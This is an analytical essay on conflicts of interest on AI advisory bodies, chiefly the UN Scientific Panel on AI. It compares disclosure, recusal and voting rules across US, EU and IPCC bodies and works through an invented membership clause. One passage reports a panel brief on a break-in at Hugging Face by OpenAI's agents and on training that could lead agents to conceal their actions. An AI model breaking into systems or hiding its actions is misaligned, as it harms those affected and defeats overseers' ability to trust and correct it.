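Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the preliminary report a week after it came out in July 2026. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named four funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions and did not separate money from help in kind. Readers therefore cannot tell from the list whether a government lent a meeting room or paid for most of the panel's work.

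The resolution supports their request for more detail, since it calls for the contributions to be public, not just the contributors' names. The panel also continues to need donors. At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings.

The researchers' objection about evidence is harder to resolve. The report warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues found that its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. This evidence included benchmark scores and estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. The panel may only summarise existing research, so it cannot run its own tests, and developers often have the only data on their newest models. But the panel could state who produced each important result, who paid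 for it and whether anyone else had repeated it.

Tucker and colleagues wrote that the missing information was "not evidence of capture", but they suspected that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk reflected the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. Such a bias would not be a financial conflict, so publishing shareholdings would not reveal it, though an explanation of how the panel chose its topics might.

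The critics disclosed their own ties. Virginia Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the critics' laboratory receives grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had received money from the Omidyar Network. These ties do not make the criticism wrong, but readers can take them into account. They could do the same for the panel's members if the UN published the members' declarations.

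On 25 September the British news outlet Byline Times made the more serious allegation that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, named the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation.

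If a donor has a stake in a developer, the people it funds may have reason to worry about the donor's reaction, as with evaluation organisations. But "financed" can mean several things. An investor in Anthropic may lose money if governments restrict its models, while someone who donated to OpenAI when it was purely a nonprofit may have no shares to protect. The size of the donation also matters, as does whether it went to the panel, a member's laboratory or a member personally.

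A conflict of interest does not show that a member changed a finding, even if the UN acknowledges the conflict. Four days before the article appeared, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The brief concluded that basic security practices had been overlooked and that current training methods could lead agents to conceal their actions. These conclusions count against the claim that members were protecting OpenAI. They do not rule out other kinds of influence, because a donor who feared losing control of AI would have welcomed the brief.

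The brief also raised a question about recusal unrelated to donors. Barral works for Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI. When the US Cyber Safety Review Board investigated Microsoft, its member from Google withdrew. The safeguards Ressa listed would not have required Barral to do the same.

### The climate panel and the Oxford proposal

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them, according to Tucker and colleagues. The IPCC's member states set its conflict-of-interest policy. On the AI panel, Oweke explains, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules, so they decide what to do about their own interests.

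Suppose a panel member consults for a company whose products the panel is discussing. On the IPCC, a committee would have to examine the contract, but the public might never hear of it. If a panel published its members' interests without having such a committee, everyone could see the contract but nobody would have to act on it. Tucker and colleagues recommend both publication and a committee, along with rules on recusal, and assign these changes to member states and the UN Secretariat. But if the UN panel's leaders write its rules of procedure, as Oweke explains, they could presumably add rules on recusal themselves.

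Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, so the IPCC is not a model for independence from them. According to the UN's FAQ, the AI panel's findings need no UN review or approval.

*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford University, would have restricted company experts to the panel's working groups. A main committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would have drafted the annual report. Each of the four working groups would also have had 15 to 20 experts, up to three of them with industry ties.

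Three members in a group of 15 is 20%, the same share as the eight with company posts on the UN panel. But under the Oxford plan, those experts would have contributed to specialist drafts while others wrote the main report. The eight are full panel members who help settle the final text.

The limit would also have stopped company employees from gathering in one group. The UN panel has seven working groups, and members ranked their preferences. If the 40 members were divided evenly, each group would have five or six, so three company employees who all chose the group on advances in AI science would make up at least half of it. The panel reduces this risk by opening every group's drafts and meetings to all members. For groups this small, a limit of one company employee would be closer to what the Oxford authors intended than their figure of three.

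### One expert on several advisory bodies

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of advanced AI that the UK commissioned after its 2023 AI summit. According to the UK government's page for the report, he is also a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General. He is a professor in Montreal, the founder of the research institute Mila and co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit working on AI safety.

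Other members also hold several roles. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy, and Neznamov combines a company job with the chair of a national commission. These roles may conflict. For example, a member who advises his government on AI strategy may find it hard to endorse a finding that the strategy is failing.

The concern with Bengio is mainly about evidence. Ressa told the General Assembly that the safety report had been an important source for the UN panel on AI's abilities and risks. If both reports reach the same conclusion, a minister may take this as confirmation from two separate groups of scientists, even though the second group partly relied on the first and the same person helped lead both. An error in the safety report could be repeated in the UN report and gain authority as a result.

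There are good reasons to accept some overlap. Someone who has just led a large review knows where the evidence is weak and can save the next group months of work. The UN panel has 39 other members, and many researchers contributed to the safety report, so Bengio could not simply repeat his own views in both. A ban on holding two seats would exclude some of the best-known experts, especially from countries with few AI researchers.

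A narrower rule could require members to publish every advisory post they hold, paid or unpaid, and keep the list current. When the panel relies on a report that a member led, someone who didn't work on that report should check its evidence, and the panel's text should disclose the connection. The rule could also bar anyone from chairing two bodies at once if both assess the same subject, while allowing them to sit on both. Bengio could then have stayed on the UN panel as an ordinary member until he finished his work on the safety report.

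## What the cases share, and a composition clause worked through

The table compares eight boards on six points that a rule about membership can settle.

| Board | Who counts as affiliated | Numbers or ratios | Who votes | Who judges conflicts | Who appoints and removes | Who can enforce the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Board (Warner's bill) | Not defined | None for outside experts | All members | The board | Commerce Secretary picks the first outside experts; the board approves replacements | The board |
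| Pipeline committees | Public members may not have a significant financial interest in the industry | Five government, five industry, five public | All members | Transportation Department | Transportation Department, at will | No penalty for leaving seats empty |
| Tobacco committee | Anyone a tobacco business paid in the past 18 months | Nine voting members, three from industry | Industry members do not | FDA | FDA | Companies cannot sue until harm is imminent |
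| FDA drug committees | Anyone with a financial interest under section 208 | No cap on waivers since 2012 | Industry representatives do not | FDA | FDA | FDA, through recusals and waivers |
| Vaccine committee (ACIP) | Anyone with a financial interest under section 208 | None in statute | All members | CDC | Health Secretary, at will | Medical groups won in a trial court; an appeal is pending |
| President's Council | Not defined | Up to 24 members, no reserved seats | All members | The order has no conflict clause | The President | The President |
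| EU Scientific Panel | Anyone a developer employs or has under contract | Up to 60 members, with national quotas | All members | European Commission | European Commission, with limited grounds for removal | European Commission |
| UN panel | Not defined | 40 members, at most two per nationality or employer | All members, usually by consensus | The panel's leaders | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel's leaders |

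The rules describe seats in the most detail and enforcement in the least. On four of the eight boards, the body that appoints the members also judges their conflicts of interest. A fixed ratio controls what kinds of people sit on a board but leaves open which individuals are chosen. The pipeline and tobacco laws, which reserve seats for industry, also limit other members' industry ties, but Warner's bill doesn't define those ties.

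### A clause for a board of 15

Suppose Congress kept the idea of Warner's board but fixed the numbers, to rule out the lopsided rosters his bill allows. It might write a clause like this invented one:

1. The board has 15 voting members: five federal officials, four independent experts, three developer-affiliated experts and three evaluation specialists.
2. A developer is any organisation, other than a university or public body, that trains general-purpose AI models and offers them to others.
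3. An expert is affiliated with a developer if:
   - she works for one, did so in the past 18 months, or is negotiating for a job with one;
   - a developer gives her more than $5,000 a year in fees, research grants or free computing, or did so in the past 18 months; or
   - she, her spouse or her minor children own at least $15,000 of shares or options in a developer, not counting diversified funds.
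4. Independent experts may have none of these ties, either at appointment or during their terms.
5. The developer-affiliated experts must have ties to three different developers, and at least two must currently work on the kind of model the law covers.
6. Evaluation specialists may not have job or share ties to a developer, but they and their employers may accept payment for testing models.
7. The Office of Government Ethics decides who must withdraw from a vote and publishes its reasons.

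No group has a majority, and developer-affiliated experts hold a fifth of the seats. The definition of a developer leaves out a bank that builds fraud-detection software for itself, so the bank's engineers could serve as independent experts. The definition includes small AI companies because their staff may also gain or lose from a threshold set for large ones.

The test for employment includes job negotiations because a professor who hopes to join a developer next month already has a reason to please it. The test for contracts counts only what a developer gives the expert, so paying for a chatbot subscription would not disqualify anyone. The $5,000 minimum allows an occasional paid lecture.

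Counting research grants is a stricter choice. The National Academies are private scientific bodies that convene expert committees to advise the government. Their *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) does not treat a grant as a conflict if the funder awarded it on merit and put no restrictions on the research or its publication. That is reasonable in a field with many funders, but an AI research group that loses one developer's support may have few others to ask, so even an unrestricted grant can make a scientist cautious.

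The $15,000 limit on shares comes from the same policy. Section 208's exemption for small holdings allows up to $25,000 for general matters, so someone with $20,000 of shares could legally join the discussion of an industry-wide standard, but the public might not regard her as independent. The $15,000 limit would also cover shares in private companies, which the exemption does not.

The 18-month look-back period matches the one for the FDA's tobacco committee. A longer period would reassure the public more, but the board would lose more expertise, because knowledge of the newest models goes out of date quickly. Shares have no look-back period because selling them ends the owner's stake. An engineer who left a developer ten months ago could not be an independent expert, but she could take the one developer-affiliated seat that does not require a current job at a developer.

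A disclosure requirement can cover a longer period than a ban. The National Academies require members to disclose relevant jobs, consulting and expert testimony from the past five years, along with public statements on the central issues. The clause could require the same, so that readers would know about a job that ended three years ago and the person who held it could still serve on the board.

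### A vote on a testing threshold

The invented board must now decide whether the law should cover any model that can break into a small simulated company network without help. The U.S. Senate text of Warner's bill requires a majority of members "present and voting" for most decisions and lets the board set its own quorum, the minimum number of members who must attend. The table applies that voting rule to the invented board.

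| Who withdraws | Members voting | Votes needed | Votes the five officials need from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| One developer employee | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| All three developer-affiliated experts | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Those three and all three evaluation specialists | 9 | 5 | 0 |

One developer employee might recuse herself because her company's next model can break into the network and its rivals' models cannot. The proposal still needs eight votes, so her recusal has the same effect as a vote against it.

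The Office of Government Ethics might instead decide that the threshold affects every large developer, in which case all three developer-affiliated experts would leave. If a low threshold would also bring the evaluation specialists' employers a lot of new work, the specialists might have to leave too. The five officials could then set the threshold even if all four independent experts opposed it. Because the officials work for the administration that asked for the advice, the government would be presenting its own view as the board's.

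Congress could prevent this by requiring eight votes no matter how many members withdrew, much as the EU panel always needs 31 votes for an alert. But if nine members remained, any two could block the proposal.

The gas pipeline committee shows that vote-counting rules can also affect the agency. Under PHMSA's *Charter of the Technical Pipeline Safety Standards Committee* (2024), the agency must publish its reasons if it rejects the conclusions of "the majority of the current members". PHMSA (2025) kept that wording when it amended the charter. If eight of 15 members attended and voted 5 to 3, the five would not be a majority of current members, so the agency could arguably reject their view without explanation. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, refers only to "the conclusions of the committee", so the charter may require less of the agency than the law does.

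Three additions would fix the invented clause without giving two members a veto:

8. A recommendation needs more than half of the votes cast, including those of at least two independent experts or evaluation specialists.
9. At least one evaluation specialist must work for an organisation that sells no tests and takes no money from developers.
10. At least eight members who are able to vote must be present, including three independent experts or evaluation specialists.

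Under item 9, one specialist could normally stay when the others withdrew. Ten members would then vote and six votes would be needed, so the officials would need at least one vote from another member. Item 8 would raise that to two. Item 8 would also matter when nobody withdrew, because without it the officials and developer-affiliated experts could outvote everyone else with their eight combined votes.

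Item 10 deals with absences and empty seats. Under bylaws from PHMSA (2011), a quorum on the pipeline committee is a majority of its current members. If only eight of the 15 seats were filled, five members would be a quorum, and three of them could win a vote. Item 10 sets a fixed minimum instead. The General Services Administration's template, *Federal Advisory Committee Bylaws*, suggests that agencies consider what mix of expertise a quorum needs, and Item 10 follows that suggestion. The drawback is that independent experts who expected to lose could prevent a vote by staying away.

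### Developer seats without votes, or a separate panel

Congress could instead keep the three developer seats but take away their votes, as it did for industry on the tobacco committee. Twelve members would then vote, and a decision would need seven votes, whichever company's model was under discussion. A developer's engineer could still point out that a proposed test had a known shortcut, but she could not vote on the threshold. On FDA drug committees, members with financial ties only to the sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour, which gives this design some support but does not prove it would work.

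She could still influence the other members, and she would hear whatever they heard about rival companies. The board could send her out when it discussed confidential material, but if it did so often, she would miss much of the work.

A separate panel for developers and other interested groups, like the EU's Advisory Forum, would solve that problem. Congress could give the three empty seats to independent experts, who would then hold seven of the board's 15 seats. If all three evaluation specialists withdrew, 12 members would remain and the officials would need two more votes for a majority. The board could send each draft threshold to the developers' panel and publish the reply before voting.

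The disadvantage is delay, since an engineer who noticed the shortcut in a draft might not be able to warn the board until the next consultation. The board could reduce this risk by inviting her to answer questions and then leave.

Non-voting seats are probably better for a board that mainly writes general testing standards, because its members need frequent technical corrections and see few trade secrets. A separate panel suits a board that investigates individual companies.

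### When nobody else has the expertise

The National Academies presume against appointing people with conflicts of interest, whereas the invented clause reserves seats for them. The Academies' policy bars anyone whose employer has a financial interest that the committee's work could directly and predictably affect, unless the conflict is "unavoidable". A conflict is unavoidable if the Academies have been unable to find someone else who has the specific expertise required, is available and has no conflict. They must disclose the conflict when they form the committee, post it on their website and record it in the committee's reports. The Academies' *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023), for example, has an appendix for such disclosures.

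A federal law sets similar conditions for the Academies' advice to government. As quoted by the US government's Office of Research Integrity, it also requires them to publish committee members' names and short biographies and let the public comment. They must do this before the appointments if practicable, and otherwise just afterwards.

In the invented clause, this approach would replace the three guaranteed developer seats with an exception:

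> The Secretary may appoint a developer-affiliated expert only after publishing the expertise the board needs, inviting the public to suggest candidates for 30 days, and explaining why no suitable unaffiliated expert was available.

Suppose the board needed someone who understood how companies train large models. An engineer who left a developer two years ago might qualify, and if she did, the Secretary would have to appoint her instead of a current employee. But if the board needed to know about training methods from the past six months, perhaps only current employees could help. The board could therefore have from zero to three developer-affiliated experts, with unaffiliated experts in the remaining seats.

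This is stricter than one of the waivers under section 208, which allows an agency to decide that its need for a person outweighs the conflict without first searching for someone else. But it still depends on how officials describe the expertise. A Secretary who wanted a particular company's engineer could ask for experience that only that engineer had. The 30-day notice would give critics a chance to object or suggest another candidate.

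The Academies' experience shows why disclosing only the recognised conflicts is not enough. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2021) criticised a 14-member committee in which two members had disclosed unavoidable conflicts and seven others, by POGO's count, had undisclosed ties to the drug industry. Together they made up a majority. The current policy's five-year disclosure rule should reveal many such ties, if members report them and staff check.

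### Political appointments and the independent seats

A member can meet every test of financial independence and still have been appointed by a politician who knew what she would say. Feinstein and Hemel (2020) studied this in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, using a random sample of 2,500 people who served on federal advisory committees between fiscal years 1997 and 2017. They could estimate the political leanings of 1,081 of them from campaign donations.

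Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones, despite the legal requirement of fair balance. On a scale from roughly −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative), a new member's expected score was 0.61 higher under President George W. Bush than under President Obama. That is about the distance between Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a former chair of the Democratic National Committee, and Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator. Members' leanings did not follow those of Congress, even on committees that Congress had created.

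More than half of the study's sample had no usable record of donations, and those people may have been less partisan. A donation also does not show that a scientist gave slanted advice. Even so, the results suggest that a rule limiting ties to developers would not stop each new administration from choosing experts who agreed with it. Feinstein and Hemel concluded that requirements for particular kinds of expertise, such as those for the EPA's clean air committee, were not enough to prevent these shifts either.

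They pointed to an unusual committee on student financial aid, which operated from 1986 to 2015. The Education Secretary chose only three of its 11 members, and congressional leaders from both parties chose the other eight. The committee also had its own budget and staff, and could report to Congress without the Secretary's approval.

The invented clause could use this design by letting the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and House each choose one of the four independent experts. But if one party held the White House and both chambers, it could still control 13 of the 15 appointments. Feinstein and Hemel also suggested limiting the number of members from one party. Allowing no more than five of the ten outside experts to belong to the same party would have more effect, and people with no party affiliation could fill the remaining seats. The Secretary might still have to pass over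 a better-qualified candidate because of the candidate's party.

Letting the board hire its own engineers might help more. They could repeat a developer's tests before members voted, and the board would rely less on the three people with developer ties. The clause would need to guarantee money for these posts, because a Secretary who controlled the budget could leave them empty.

These changes have a democratic drawback. Feinstein and Hemel argued that sympathetic outside advisers can help an elected administration check what career officials tell it. In 2001, Christine Todd Whitman, President Bush's EPA administrator, doubted and withdrew a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water that her predecessors had approved. An advisory group then found the staff's cost estimate credible, and after further scientific review she adopted the same limit. Her case suggests that outside advisers can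 also persuade a sceptical official that career staff were right.

Letting congressional leaders choose members would also limit the board's powers. The Constitution restricts who may appoint federal officers, but Feinstein and Hemel explain that this restriction has long been understood not to cover purely advisory posts. The clause should therefore leave the final decision on the threshold to the Secretary. It would be much harder to let Congress appoint members to a federal version of California's proposed board, which could have blocked regulations.

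Fixed numbers and a definition of affiliation might also make the clause easier to enforce. If the Secretary gave an independent seat to someone who had left a developer six months earlier, a qualified candidate who had applied for that seat could point to a specific broken rule. Feinstein and Hemel cite a 2004 appeals ruling that allowed two people, at an early stage of their case, to challenge the membership of a committee that had to be fairly balanced. They thought a similar claim about party quotas was far from certain to succeed, so Congress should say in the clause that rejected candidates may sue.
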